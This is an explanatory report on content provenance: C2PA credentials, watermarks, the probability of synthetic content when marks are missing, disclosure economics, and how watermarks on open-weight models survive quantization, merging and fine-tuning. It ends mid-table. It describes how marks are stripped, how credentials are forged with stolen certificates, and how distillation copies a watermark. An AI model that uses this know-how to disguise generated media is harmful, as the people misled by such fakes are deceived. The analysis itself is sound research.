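# Treating unlabeled content and unregistered models as suspect: how the rules work and what they do to open models

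## Marks, labels and the degrees of suspicion

Default suspicion is a rule or habit of treating media without a mark of origin, or an AI model without the marking or registration that a law requires, as untrustworthy until someone shows otherwise. The practice grew out of efforts to make AI output recognizable. People now struggle to tell AI-generated photographs, voices and video from recordings, and China, the European Union, South Korea and California have passed laws that require companies to disclose when AI made something. Once some content is marked or labeled, viewers, platforms and lawmakers have to decide how to treat the rest.

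Suppose two pictures appear in the same social media feed. A bystander took one at a street protest with a phone that does not add marks. The other shows a protest that never happened, and someone made it with an image model downloaded from the internet that does not add marks either. A program that searches both files for marks finds none. Viewers who treat the two pictures alike will either believe the fake or reject the genuine photograph. How much the missing mark should affect their judgment depends on what share of genuine files and what share of AI-made files carry marks.

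### The tools

Provenance metadata is data attached to a file that records its origin and edits. Cameras have long saved a simple form of it, such as the date and camera model, which anyone can alter with free software. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body whose steering committee includes Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the BBC, developed a signed version. The standard is also called C2PA, and users see it under the brand name Content Credentials.

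In the signed version, as C2PA's introductory explainer describes it, a camera or program records when a file was created, with what tool, and whether AI was involved. It adds a hash, a short value computed from the content that changes if the content changes, and signs the record and hash together with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can later use a verifier to recompute the hash and check the signature, which reveals tampering with either the content or the recorded information. The verifier also checks the signer's certificate against a trust list of certificate issuers whose signatures it accepts.

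According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), a check can end in "valid" (the attached record is intact, but the signer may not be on the trust list), "trusted" (the record is intact and the signer is on the list) or "no Content Credentials found". The last result covers both files that never had credentials and files that lost them. Even a trusted result applies only to the record, so a news agency's signature on a staged photograph would still check out.

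Metadata is also easy to remove. A screenshot does not carry over the original file's metadata, and some social media sites discard metadata on upload. *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026), a guide from IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, describes removability as a design choice, because many legitimate tools strip metadata and forcing it to persist might harm compatibility and users' control over their files. LinkedIn puts a "cr" pin on images with valid credentials but serves a copy without them, so a reader who saves the picture there cannot verify its credentials.

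A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content itself. An encoder alters pixels or sound slightly, in a pattern people do not notice, and a matching detector can often find that pattern even after the file has been compressed or cropped. A watermark can hold very little information, so it may contain only a reference number that leads to a fuller record in a database. Detection is statistical, so the detector sometimes misses a watermark and sometimes reports one that is not there. IPTC warns that others can easily reverse-engineer a watermarking method once it is public, so the systems in commercial use, including Google's SynthID, are proprietary. Adobe did publish its TrustMark method, but IPTC considers it useful only against accidental loss of metadata.

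Fingerprinting often comes up in the same discussions, but it adds nothing to the file. A service computes a value from the content, stores it, and later looks for near matches, so it can recognize only content that somebody has already registered.

None of these tools helps with a file that never carried a mark and that nobody registered. Such files can be checked only with AI detectors, classifiers that estimate from the content alone whether AI made it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of all these tools, gives a ballpark figure of 95 percent accuracy for the company's own detectors on output from known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. It also cites work in which off-the-shelf image detectors scored below 70 percent on a demanding benchmark, and in which deliberate attacks cut the share of deepfakes caught to below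 30 percent in some cases. Detectors can produce false positives, flagging human-made content as AI-generated, and this could happen to the bystander's photograph. The Microsoft team argues that better detectors do not remove the problem, because people trust a good detector's errors more than a bad one's.

A label is a notice that people can see or hear, such as a caption under a post or a line of text across an image. Labels often depend on machine-readable tools. TikTok, for instance, reads the C2PA metadata in uploaded files and automatically labels a post if the metadata records AI generation. Labels printed on the image are the easiest signal to fake, since anyone can crop one off or paste one on.

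### AI marks and authenticity credentials

The same tools carry two different kinds of information, and much of the confusion about missing marks comes from mixing them up. An AI mark is a machine-readable signal that AI generated or altered the content. An authenticity credential is a signed record of which device or organization captured or published a piece of media. The C2PA format can hold either. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft attach Content Credentials to AI output. Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony sell cameras that attach them to photographs, and France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcast. The presence of Content Credentials therefore doesn't by itself show whether a picture came from a camera or an image generator.

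Someone who wants to pass off a generated picture as real has to remove its AI mark or obtain an authenticity credential for it. AI marks therefore need to be hard to remove, and authenticity credentials need to be hard to forge.

A missing AI mark also means something different from a missing authenticity credential. An untouched photograph has no AI mark, so where AI marks are the only signal in use, a file without one looks like a photograph. Senator Becker, the sponsor of SB 1000, California's 2026 revision of its marking law, described this as a defect of visible labels. In a statement in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), the senator said that they create a binary signal in which unlabeled content passes for authentic whether or not it is. Suspicion of everything unmarked makes sense only when authenticity credentials are so common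 that people expect a genuine photograph to have one.

California's plan, as the committee describes it, has three steps: label all generated content "fake", label a significant portion of real content "real", and display the labels prominently online. In Engadget's *Instagram chief*, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, predicts that platforms will get worse at spotting AI content as AI improves. He concludes that it will be more practical to mark real media, with camera makers signing images at capture.

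A record that AI altered an image, or that a camera took it, can mislead even when every signature is valid. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who uses an AI editing tool to change a trivial patch of a genuine photograph. The tool accurately records that AI altered the image, and a crude verifier then presents the whole photograph as AI-made. Another attacker strips the marks from a generated picture, takes a screen capture and signs it with a stolen certificate, adding a statement that a camera took it. Young and colleagues recommend that verifiers counter the first attack by showing where the edit happened, with a thumbnail of the original if possible. The defense against the second is a trust list that its keepers update promptly, which works only once somebody has noticed and reported the theft.

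### Models outside their developer's reach

Whoever made the false protest picture used an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. An open-source AI system, strictly defined, also comes with its code and enough information about its training data for others to study and rebuild it, under a license that lets anyone use, change and share it. Many models that people call open source come with little more than weights. The difference matters little for marking, because weights and a program to run them are enough to generate images. A model host is a site, such as Hugging Face or GitHub, where people download weights or code.

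When a company runs a model on its own servers, every image passes through its software, so it can attach metadata, add a watermark, and close the accounts of customers who abuse the service. A developer who publishes weights gives up these controls. Users hold copies that nobody can recall and can run them in any software they choose. If marking is a separate step after generation, users can delete it. Protective software on the user's computer does little to prevent this because, as Young and colleagues point out, most operating systems let a PC's owner replace or modify any program, including the one that writes C2PA records. The developer can still use the license to forbid removing the marks, but enforcing that term requires identifying who broke it.

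### Five degrees

Default suspicion ranges from a shrug to a prohibition. In order of severity:

1. A viewer privately doubts the content. C2PA, for example, tells organizations that adopt its standard to treat files with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously".
2. A platform attaches a notice that the content may be AI-made, as China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require when a platform finds no mark in the metadata and no declaration from the user but does detect other traces of AI.
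3. A platform reduces the content's reach. The Chinese social network Xiaohongshu announced in February 2026 that it would restrict the distribution of AI posts whose authors had not labeled them, as Dou (2026), in *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash*, reported.
4. A host refuses to carry a model, which California will oblige hosts to do from January 1, 2027, when they know that a system lacks the required hidden disclosures, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).
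5. The law forbids someone to offer the model at all. Under SB 1000, in the text that CalMatters (2026) publishes, a licensee who has modified a system so that it no longer complies must, once the developer gives notice, repair it or stop using it and making it available.

Even the mildest of these, caution, is in dispute, and C2PA's own advice has varied. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without credentials. It adds that credentials are optional and that it did not intend a two-tier system, so nobody should judge a file purely by whether it has them. C2PA advises caution in later guidance for businesses and government bodies that are setting up their own checks. A newsroom or an agency with a verifier and some staff can be wary of every unsigned file in a way that a person scrolling through a feed cannot. IPTC would extend the wariness to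 everyone. It hopes that the absence of C2PA metadata will in future be enough to indicate that content might not be trustworthy. Young and colleagues see a danger in this, because people who film human rights abuses often have no signing device to hand, and their footage would be among the first to lose credibility.

The Chinese notice and Xiaohongshu's restriction both require some positive sign that AI made the content, so a missing mark alone does not trigger either. If a file has no mark or label, that sign has to come from a detector or a human reviewer. The bystander's photograph therefore keeps its reach unless the platform mistakes it for AI output, and the invented protest keeps its reach until the platform recognizes it as AI-generated. This approach is subject to detector errors. A viewer who doubts everything without a credential doesn't need a detector, but doubts more of the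 genuine material.

### From suspect files to suspect models

Refusals to host and legal bans treat the system that makes files, rather than a single file, as suspect, so they call for different evidence. A missing mark on a picture is a clue to the picture's history, but often a poor one. A host or regulator can check whether a model marks its output by running it and examining the result. This check covers only the copy on the host's site, and users may alter the model after downloading it.

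Suspicion of content leads to suspicion of models because some generators don't mark their output. Young and colleagues write that malicious content from open-source models will not carry disclosures. As long as such models are easy to get, unmarked content may still be AI-generated, however faithfully the large companies mark their own output. A lawmaker who wants a missing mark to be evidence that content is not AI-generated has to reduce the supply of generators that leave no mark, which means regulating developers and hosts.

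California's legislation followed this path within two years. Its 2024 law covered only systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. The 2025 amendment required large platforms to read and display provenance data and added the rule for hosts. SB 1000 then removed the user threshold, so the marking duty now applies to developers of any size whose systems are publicly accessible in the state. Under such rules, a model can become unacceptable even if it has never produced a deceptive image, because its existence weakens what people can infer from everyone else's unmarked files.

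Authenticity credentials can make the absence of a mark informative without any change to models, because a camera can attach a credential regardless of what image generators do. The burden then falls on people whose devices cannot sign what they record. From January 1, 2028, California will require makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders to give buyers the option of including authenticity data. The rule covers only devices produced for sale in the state from that date on, so it excludes the phones and cameras people already own.

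## What a missing mark proves

Proponents of distrusting recordings by default argue that people should treat them as they already treat text. Anyone can type a sentence and attribute it to someone else, so readers judge a written claim by its source, and journalism and libel law developed around that habit. Photographs, audio and video won more trust because convincing fakes took money and skill. AI has removed most of the need for either, so proponents conclude that people should believe a recording only when its source or other evidence supports it.

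Around the turn of 2026, Adam Mosseri of Instagram wrote in a post quoted by TechSpot that people will go from assuming that what they see is real to "starting with skepticism". According to The Decoder's *Instagram CEO argues humans must override their instinct*, he expects the adjustment to take years because people are wired to believe their eyes, and he wants them to look harder at who is sharing something and why. Ian Goodfellow, who co-invented an early technique for generating fake images, made a similar prediction in 2017, calling it "a little bit of a fluke, historically" that people could ever rely on video as proof.

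In a 2026 essay for the journalism nonprofit Poynter, Adam Rose, a fellow at the Starling Lab, a university research program on data integrity, wants companies to label what is real. He expects that once provenance data become the norm, their absence will be a signal to audiences to be skeptical. He concedes that few devices or social media platforms have fully adopted any provenance standard.

### The premises

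The argument depends on detectors falling behind generators. In *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) tested twenty detectors on ten image generators released between December 2022 and May 2026. The best detector available when each generator came out was right 99.5 percent of the time on the 2022 models and 76 percent on the 2026 models. Most of the others did little better than chance on the newest models. When the researchers altered the images by amounts too small to notice, every detector's accuracy fell below 2 percent.

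They also give a reason to expect no recovery. A capable enough generator can reproduce a genuine photograph exactly, for instance one it memorized in training, and no classifier can tell the two identical files apart. Their own tool therefore has a narrower aim. It tries to recreate a picture with each of a set of open-weight generators, and certifies the picture as authentic only if all of them fail. The team can set the threshold so that at most 1 percent of generated images pass, but fewer genuine pictures pass as generators improve. Of 3,000 images collected from Reddit, a 2022 generator failed to recreate 1,116, and the 2024 generators failed to recreate at most 79.

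This strongly supports the premise when somebody has tried to disguise a fake. The support is weaker for ordinary uploads, because a detector that is right three times in four still gives a platform some information, and Microsoft puts its own detectors at 95 percent on known generators.

A further premise is that AI marks cannot fill the gap, because people who want to hide a fake can use an open-weight generator that doesn't add them.

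Proponents also point out that people already dismiss genuine recordings as fake. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on tape can deny the tape, an advantage that the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend." Rose cites a video of Alex Pretti, whom federal agents killed in Minneapolis. The video showed an earlier encounter with agents and surfaced days after the killing, and many commenters insisted that AI had made it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a study of evidence before the International Criminal Court, describes how a commander confronted with a video of an unlawful order can say that someone cloned the voice, and how that claim can have procedural value even if the judges reject it.

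This premise supports distrust by default less well than proponents suggest. If judges and viewers presume that unsigned recordings are fake, signed recordings become harder to deny, but the commander no longer has to allege cloning to deny the unsigned video. He can point out that it has no credential.

The last premise is that signing at capture makes faking expensive enough to matter. A forger can still point a signing camera at a screen playing a generated video. One proposed defense is for phones to also record depth, motion and sound, and check that all the recordings fit the same scene. A government agency might still fool such a phone, but most private forgers could not afford to.

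### What the arithmetic allows

Even if every premise holds, a viewer still needs to know how much to doubt a particular unmarked file. That depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the share of content that is synthetic, meaning AI-generated, *m* the share of synthetic content that arrives with an AI mark, and *a* the share of genuine content that arrives with an authenticity credential. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

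P(synthetic | nothing attached) = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

The formula can be worked out by counting files. In a feed of 1,000 files with *p* at 0.2, 200 are synthetic and 800 are genuine. The next step is to remove every file that arrives with a mark or a credential and count how many of each kind remain.

| Synthetic files marked (*m*) | Genuine files with credentials (*a*) | Synthetic files left | Genuine files left | Chance that a file with nothing attached is synthetic |
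|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 20 | 800 | 2% |
| 0% | 90% | 200 | 80 | 71% |
| 90% | 90% | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 30% | 1% | 140 | 792 | 15% |

These examples assume that 20 percent of pictures are synthetic. If generators mark 90 percent of their files and cameras sign none, an unmarked picture is almost certainly genuine. If cameras sign 90 percent and generators mark none, it is probably synthetic. If both rates are 90 percent, the missing mark is no evidence either way, and the chance that the picture is synthetic remains 20 percent.

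Equivalently, a missing mark multiplies the odds that a file is synthetic by (1 − m)/(1 − a), so it raises suspicion only if genuine content carries credentials more often than synthetic content carries marks. Marking more AI content therefore makes unmarked content safer to believe. The law is pushing *m* up. The European Union's marking duty took effect on August 2, 2026, and by then about 190 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had signed the accompanying code of practice, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). If the duty works while signing cameras stay rare, viewers will have less reason to suspect an unmarked file than before.

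A missing mark justifies suspicion only if *a* is very high. If *p* is 0.2 and generators mark none of their files, an unmarked file is more likely to be synthetic than genuine only when more than 75 percent of genuine content carries credentials. If generators mark nine files in ten, the threshold rises to 97.5 percent.

The chance that an unsigned picture is synthetic also depends on the starting share *p*, so Mosseri's advice to look at who is sharing makes sense. Suppose cameras sign 90 percent of genuine pictures and generators mark nothing. If 2 percent of a source's pictures are synthetic, an unsigned picture from that source has a 17 percent chance of being synthetic. If half are synthetic, the chance is 91 percent.

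*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, adds a detector to a similar calculation. A voter sees a political recording that has no credential and has passed a detector, which catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine recordings. If 30 percent of recordings are synthetic and no genuine ones carry credentials, the recording is 96 percent likely to be genuine. If 90 percent of genuine recordings carry credentials, the figure drops to 69 percent. The textbook treats this drop as how provenance is meant to work, because it gives people a reason to sign their recordings.

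That 69 percent depends heavily on the detector. If forgers disguise their fakes as well as Hashmi and colleagues did, nearly all of the fakes get past it, and the same formula gives about 18 percent. The calculation also assumes that nobody can forge a credential, but someone with a stolen signing certificate could.

### Deceivers don't mark

The value of *m* is an average over everyone who uses AI. People who mean to deceive avoid marks, so *m* is close to zero for their output even if the average is high.

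Suppose that 20 of the 200 synthetic files in the feed are meant to fool people, and the other 180 are illustrations, jokes and advertisements. Generators mark all 180 and none of the 20, so *m* is 0.9. The chance that an unmarked file is synthetic falls from 20 percent to about 2 percent. But the chance that an unmarked file is a deceptive fake rises slightly, from 20 in 1,000 (2.0 percent) before marking to 20 in 820 (2.4 percent) after. A viewer who becomes less careful because fewer unmarked files are synthetic is no safer from deceptive fakes.

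Credentials on genuine content change this figure much more. If 90 percent of the 800 genuine files also carry them, only 80 remain unsigned alongside the 20 deceptive ones, and an unmarked file has a 20 percent chance of being a deceptive fake. That justifies checking a file before sharing it, but not presuming it is fake, since four in five unmarked files are still genuine.

Content can also be deceptive without being synthetic. The textbook's account of India's 2024 election describes fabricated clips of politicians and film actors, but the clip with the greatest political effect was a real speech by a senior minister, edited to reverse its meaning. A search for signs of AI generation would not have caught it. A camera's signature on the original recording could have helped, because the edited version would no longer have matched it.

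### Silence as bad news

So far *m* and *a* have been fixed numbers, but people often choose whether to disclose. Economists have a theory of what others should infer when someone doesn't.

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, why buyers can take a seller's silence as a sign of low quality. Suppose sellers have goods of every quality from 0 to 100, in equal numbers, and can prove the quality at no cost. If nobody offers proof, buyers pay for the average, 50. Every seller with goods above 50 then has a reason to offer proof. Buyers realize that the remaining silent sellers' goods average 25, so sellers above 25 offer proof as well, and the process repeats until only those with the worst goods stay silent. Economists call this unraveling. Default suspicion applies the same reasoning to pictures. It assumes that anyone with a genuine photograph would sign it,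 so anyone who presents an unsigned one must have something to hide.

Unraveling requires that buyers know the seller has the information, that proof is free and believable, and that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. Later work relaxed these conditions in turn. In 1983, Robert Verrecchia analyzed the case where disclosure is costly. If proof costs 10 in the example above, sellers with quality below 20 stay silent, because proof would raise their price by less than it costs, and buyers pay 10 for an unproven good. Buyers can still infer that a silent seller's quality is below 20, but not that it is the worst.

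*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) considers managers who may have no information to disclose. If half the sellers in the example cannot prove anything, buyers pay about 41 for a silent seller's goods. Sellers who have proof, but whose goods are worth less than 41, then stay silent too. Buyers overpay these sellers and underpay many honest sellers who had no proof.

In the laboratory, people often read too little into silence. In Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), one player held private information and decided whether to reveal it to another. Theory predicts that all but those with the very worst news will disclose it, but players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. Someone scrolling a feed seldom learns whether an unlabeled picture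 was synthetic, so they mostly lack the feedback that corrected the players. While few cameras sign their photographs, this credulity does little harm to a viewer's judgment of an unsigned one, because the missing credential carries almost no information. If signing became common, the same credulity would lead viewers to trust unsigned photographs too much.

Recent models apply the same ideas to AI content. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a platform whose creators can work by hand, use AI and disclose it, or use AI and hide it. Viewers value content less when it has an AI label, by an amount that varies by creator, and less still when the platform catches a creator hiding AI use.

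The model predicts that creators whose audiences dislike AI most will work by hand, those whose audiences barely mind will disclose their use of AI, and those in between will conceal it. The paper's illustrative settings include a detector that is right 60 percent of the time. With those settings, no penalty for concealment, and AI work that is as good as human work at half the cost, the paper's equations give 51 percent of creators working by hand, 26 percent using AI secretly and 23 percent using it openly. About 17 percent of unlabeled content is then synthetic. A penalty of roughly 11 percent of a human-made post's revenue, imposed on those the platform catches, would end the concealment.

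The platform doesn't always want to stop creators from concealing their use of AI. As AI content gets better, the penalty that maximizes the platform's profit falls to zero, because labels drive viewers away from content that earns it money. Requiring disclosure raises the platform's profit only when AI quality and cost savings are both moderate, and it always lowers creators' total profit. A weakness of the model is its assumption that viewers value unlabeled content fully, even when they could guess that much of it is synthetic. If viewers discounted unlabeled content, creators would earn less by concealing AI use, but those who worked by hand would also earn less unless they could prove it.

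*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that producers who gain when buyers can't tell AI work from human work have no reason to disclose their use of AI, so voluntary disclosure is informative only when backed by audits, legal liability or purchasing rules.

### The photographer and the developer

The bystander at the protest, whose phone cannot sign photographs, is like the managers in Dye's model who have nothing to disclose. The photograph is genuine, but the bystander has no proof to offer. How much doubt it attracts depends on how many other people buy equipment that can sign. If 20 percent of content is synthetic (*p* = 0.2) and none of it carries AI marks, the chance that such a picture is synthetic rises from 20 percent when 1 percent of genuine content carries credentials to 71 percent when 90 percent does.

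Verrecchia's disclosure costs apply to photographers who could sign their images but leave them unmarked out of caution. *Holding the Line*, a Princeton study of verification in journalism by Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues (2026), reports that news organizations sometimes send people into hostile places with devices that don't write C2PA data, because a regime could use the data to track them. Publishing the full record of a photograph can also reveal the location of a reporter or an anonymous source. *What is Instagram's Adam Mosseri really saying in his year-end memo?*, a critical commentary, warns that attaching identities to posts would deter activists from posting.

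Other publishers sign their work, but the credentials are lost before readers see it. Schellmann and colleagues describe a news organization that keeps credentials intact inside its own systems, but its publishing software doesn't support C2PA, so its photographs reach readers without them. Unraveling cannot work if readers never receive the disclosure.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) proposes a more modest goal for credentials, which is to raise confidence in verified content while accepting that the rest of the internet will stay noisy. This works when adoption is low. If 1 percent of genuine files are signed, those files become much more credible, and the unsigned ones lose about a fifth of a percentage point of credibility. Unsigned files lose more as adoption grows, because each genuine file that gains a signature leaves a larger share of fakes among the rest.

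A viewer can limit the unfairness by estimating how often people in the sender's position sign their pictures and using that figure for *a*. If an agency gives all its staff signing cameras and preserves the credentials through publication, a missing credential on one of its pictures is a serious warning. For a passerby with a ten-year-old phone, *a* is zero, so a missing credential is no evidence at all. Newsrooms can make this distinction because they can ask who took the picture, but it is lost under an automatic rule that treats every unsigned upload alike.

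If an open-weight model marks its output, its developer can easily prove this for the published copy. Therefore, if a developer could easily add marking and doesn't claim to have done so, others can reasonably assume that the published copy leaves its output unmarked. They cannot assume that the developer meant to help people deceive others, because a small team may have found the work too burdensome, or may have released the model before anyone expected marking.

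A developer cannot prove what happens to a model after users download it, because users who remove the marking seldom tell anyone. Like the uninformed managers in Dye's model, the developer has no information to give, so careful and careless developers look the same on this point. A host that refuses unmarked models can hold both accountable for the files they upload, but the share of synthetic content that reaches viewers with a mark also depends on whether the marking survives in the copies people run.

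## Marking the output of models anyone can download

Whether a mark still appears when people run their own copies of a model depends largely on the step at which the developer added it. Generating a picture or a paragraph takes several steps, and a developer can add a mark at any of them, but publishing the weights gives users control of every step. At some steps the mark is missing unless the user's software adds it, while at others it appears by default unless someone changes the model.

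### Four places to add a mark

In the simplest method, a separate program adds a watermark or metadata to the finished picture or recording. Developers can download such programs, and *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) compares many of them for images, audio and video. Licenses narrow the choice, because several projects release their code and trained weights under different terms, and some forbid commercial use. Whoever runs the model controls the marking step. A company that offers a downloaded model as an online service can add its own marks, while a person running the same model at home may use software that adds none.

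A developer can also mark text during sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The weights supply a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a separate routine, the sampler, picks one. A watermark can influence that choice, as Google's SynthID does for text. The sampler is part of whatever software the user runs. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, point out that this software may not support watermarking, so the mark can be lost even if no one decided to remove it.

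Many image generators work on a compressed version of the picture, which a component called the decoder then turns into pixels. A developer can retrain the decoder so that it watermarks every picture. The decoder is part of the download, so the mark appears in pictures made with any software that runs the model as published. Users can still alter the decoder to avoid the mark, but that takes extra effort.

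The remaining place for the mark is the model's weights. The developer trains or edits them so that ordinary sampling produces marked output, with no separate marking step that a user could skip. But users also control the weights, and any change they make may weaken the mark, even if they don't know it is there.

A determined user can disable a mark in any of these places. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that a strong enough adversary can remove any text watermark, and adds that someone able to train a good model does not need to remove one. The measurements below mostly concern people who adapt a model for their own purposes and have no interest in its mark.

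### A text watermark step by step

Much of the later work on text builds on a scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) published in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. The developer chooses a secret key and two numbers: γ, the share of the vocabulary that will count as "green", and δ, the size of the bias toward green tokens. The software then repeats four steps for every token:

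1. It combines the key with the preceding token to set a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, with share γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest. The same key and preceding token always give the same split, so anyone with the key can rebuild it later.
3. The model computes a score for each token. The software adds δ to the scores of the green tokens and converts all the scores to probabilities.
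4. The sampler draws a token as usual.

Adding 2 to a green token's score multiplies its odds against any red token by about 7.4. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green and every token fits equally well, about 71 percent of the tokens drawn will be green. Often only one token fits. After "Barack", the model will write "Obama" whatever its color, because a bias of 2 is too small to make another token competitive. This protects the quality of the text but leaves little of the mark in predictable passages, such as computer code or a famous quotation.

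To check a text, the key's owner rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. The model isn't needed. A writer who knows nothing of the key will pick green tokens at a rate of about γ, so the test measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and the denominator is the standard deviation of G in unmarked text. With γ = 0.25, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens would contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the passage contains 90, then z = 40 / 6.1, or about 6.5. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest treating a text as marked when z exceeds 4, which in this case takes at least 75 green tokens. Unmarked text exceeds that threshold about three times in 100,000. In their test, with half the vocabulary green, the detector caught 98.4 percent of marked 200-token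 passages. The passages it missed were mostly predictable text, including near copies of human writing that the model had memorized.

The formula treats the count as following a bell curve, which *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes is an approximation for long texts. In the example above, the bell curve gives unmarked text about a one in 31 billion chance of having 90 or more green tokens, while the exact binomial calculation gives about one in 1.5 billion. Both are small enough for any practical purpose, but the approximation understates the risk of false accusations. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that the z-test flags unmarked text more often than its stated rate. Repetition causes another error, because a phrase that happens to score green does so every time it recurs. Counting each phrase only once avoids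 this.

Detection also depends on length. With the same 45 percent share of green tokens, a passage needs about 75 tokens for z to reach 4, so the detector can miss a one-line comment from a marked model.

### Marks inside the model

The first three steps above run in software around the model, so publishing only the weights leaves the marking out. For images, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) moved the mark into the decoder in *The Stable Signature*. They first train two networks together, one to hide a string of bits in a picture and one to read the bits back after cropping or compression. They then discard the first network and retrain the image model's decoder until the second network finds a chosen 48-bit signature in the decoder's images, with a penalty for visible changes. The retraining uses fewer than 500 images and takes a minute on one graphics processor.

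The detector counts how many of the 48 bits match. An unrelated picture should match about 24. If the threshold is 41, an unrelated picture will pass by chance roughly three times in 10 million. With a much stricter threshold that allows one false alarm in a billion, the team detected 99 percent of unedited pictures, 84 percent of pictures cropped to a tenth of their area, and 65 percent after a combination of cropping, brightening and compression. A developer who gives each customer a separate copy can put a different signature in each one and trace pictures to customers. Everyone who downloads a public model gets the same file, so the signature can identify only the model.

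Text models have no such decoder, so researchers have instead taught the whole model to write marked text. Gu and colleagues call their method watermark distillation. A "teacher" model writes with the green-list bias applied during sampling. A "student", which begins as a copy of the same model, is trained until its own unbiased probabilities match the teacher's biased ones. The student, a copy of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, learned strong marks well. Unmarked text would reach the green count of its typical 200-token passage only about seven times in a billion. A version that chose the green list from two preceding tokens instead of one was much harder to learn, and about one in ten unmarked passages would score at least as high as the student's typical passage. The learned marks remained detectable after changes to the sampling settings and random edits to 20 or 30 percent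 of the tokens, but not after further training on ordinary text.

Distillation also lets outsiders copy a mark. In one experiment, the same team trained a different model on marked text from a safety-trained chatbot. That model then answered 71 percent of a set of toxic questions with harmful text that carried a statistical trace of the chatbot's watermark. A mark that someone can learn from samples is therefore weak evidence of which company's model wrote a text. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that the problem matters less for models that are already open, because a user can usually get the real model to write the harmful text.

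Other methods edit the weights directly. Christ and colleagues add a small random number, drawn once and kept secret, to the model's final score for each token in the vocabulary. Tokens with positive numbers then turn up slightly more often. The detector adds up the secret numbers for each distinct token in a text, and about 300 tokens are enough for a reliable answer.

Christ and colleagues also prove that the mark is hard to remove for an adversary who has only the marked model and no better guess at the original than the marked version itself. Because the direction back to the original is unknown, the adversary must change the scores by far more than the developer did, by a factor that grows nearly as fast as the square root of the vocabulary size. Changes that large make the text worse. In tests on OPT-6.7B, an older open model, the researchers' strongest attack brought detection down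 to 50 percent only when the quality score had fallen to 0 out of 100.

The proof covers adversaries who change nothing but those final scores and know little about what good unmarked text looks like. Fine-tuning on human writing gives an adversary that knowledge, so the proof doesn't cover it. The scheme also adds a component that prominent open models don't have, and Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the mark isn't durable on current designs.

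A newer method, *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026), builds the green lists into the model's last layer. At each token, the model's internal state selects approximately one of a fixed set of lists, and the layer raises the scores of the tokens on that list. The method detects at least 99 percent of marked passages at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Sentences with similar meanings lead to similar lists, so the mark holds up fairly well when another model rewrites the text. The detector still caught 91 percent of passages from Llama 2 and 79 percent of those from Mistral 7B after rewriting.

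The OpenStamp detector compares how likely a text is under the marked weights and under the original ones, so the developer has to keep the original last layer private and run the detector as a service. The method therefore doesn't work for models whose unmarked weights are already public. The team released marked copies of four such models, all popular, but these can only serve as demonstrations. The detector also lacks a fixed error rate, because the typical score of unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it.

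### What ordinary changes do to the marks

People seldom use open models as published. Gloaguen and colleagues point to almost 200,000 models on Hugging Face, with more than 200 million downloads, as evidence that sharing edited versions is a main use of open models. They define a mark's durability as its ability to survive such edits, and sort the common edits into four types. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Pruning sets some weights to zero. Merging blends the weights of two or more models into one. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new data, either by updating all the weights or through LoRA, a method that uses less computing power by training only a small add-on.

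The researchers marked Llama 2 7B in several ways, applied each edit to the marked models, and had every edited model write 100 passages of 200 tokens. The table gives the share of passages the detector still recognized, with its threshold set to flag 5 percent of unmarked text. The middle column covers GaussMark, which adds random noise to a chosen part of the weights, and the last covers the token-score method of Christ and colleagues.

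| Change to the marked model | Distilled green list | GaussMark | Shifted token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| Half the weights pruned | 100% | 97% | not tested |
| Even merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| 500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text | 35% | 48% | 24% |
| 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text | 22% | 29% | 23% |
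| 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on math problems | 55% | 66% | 51% |
| 2,500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on math problems | 99% | 96% | 95% |

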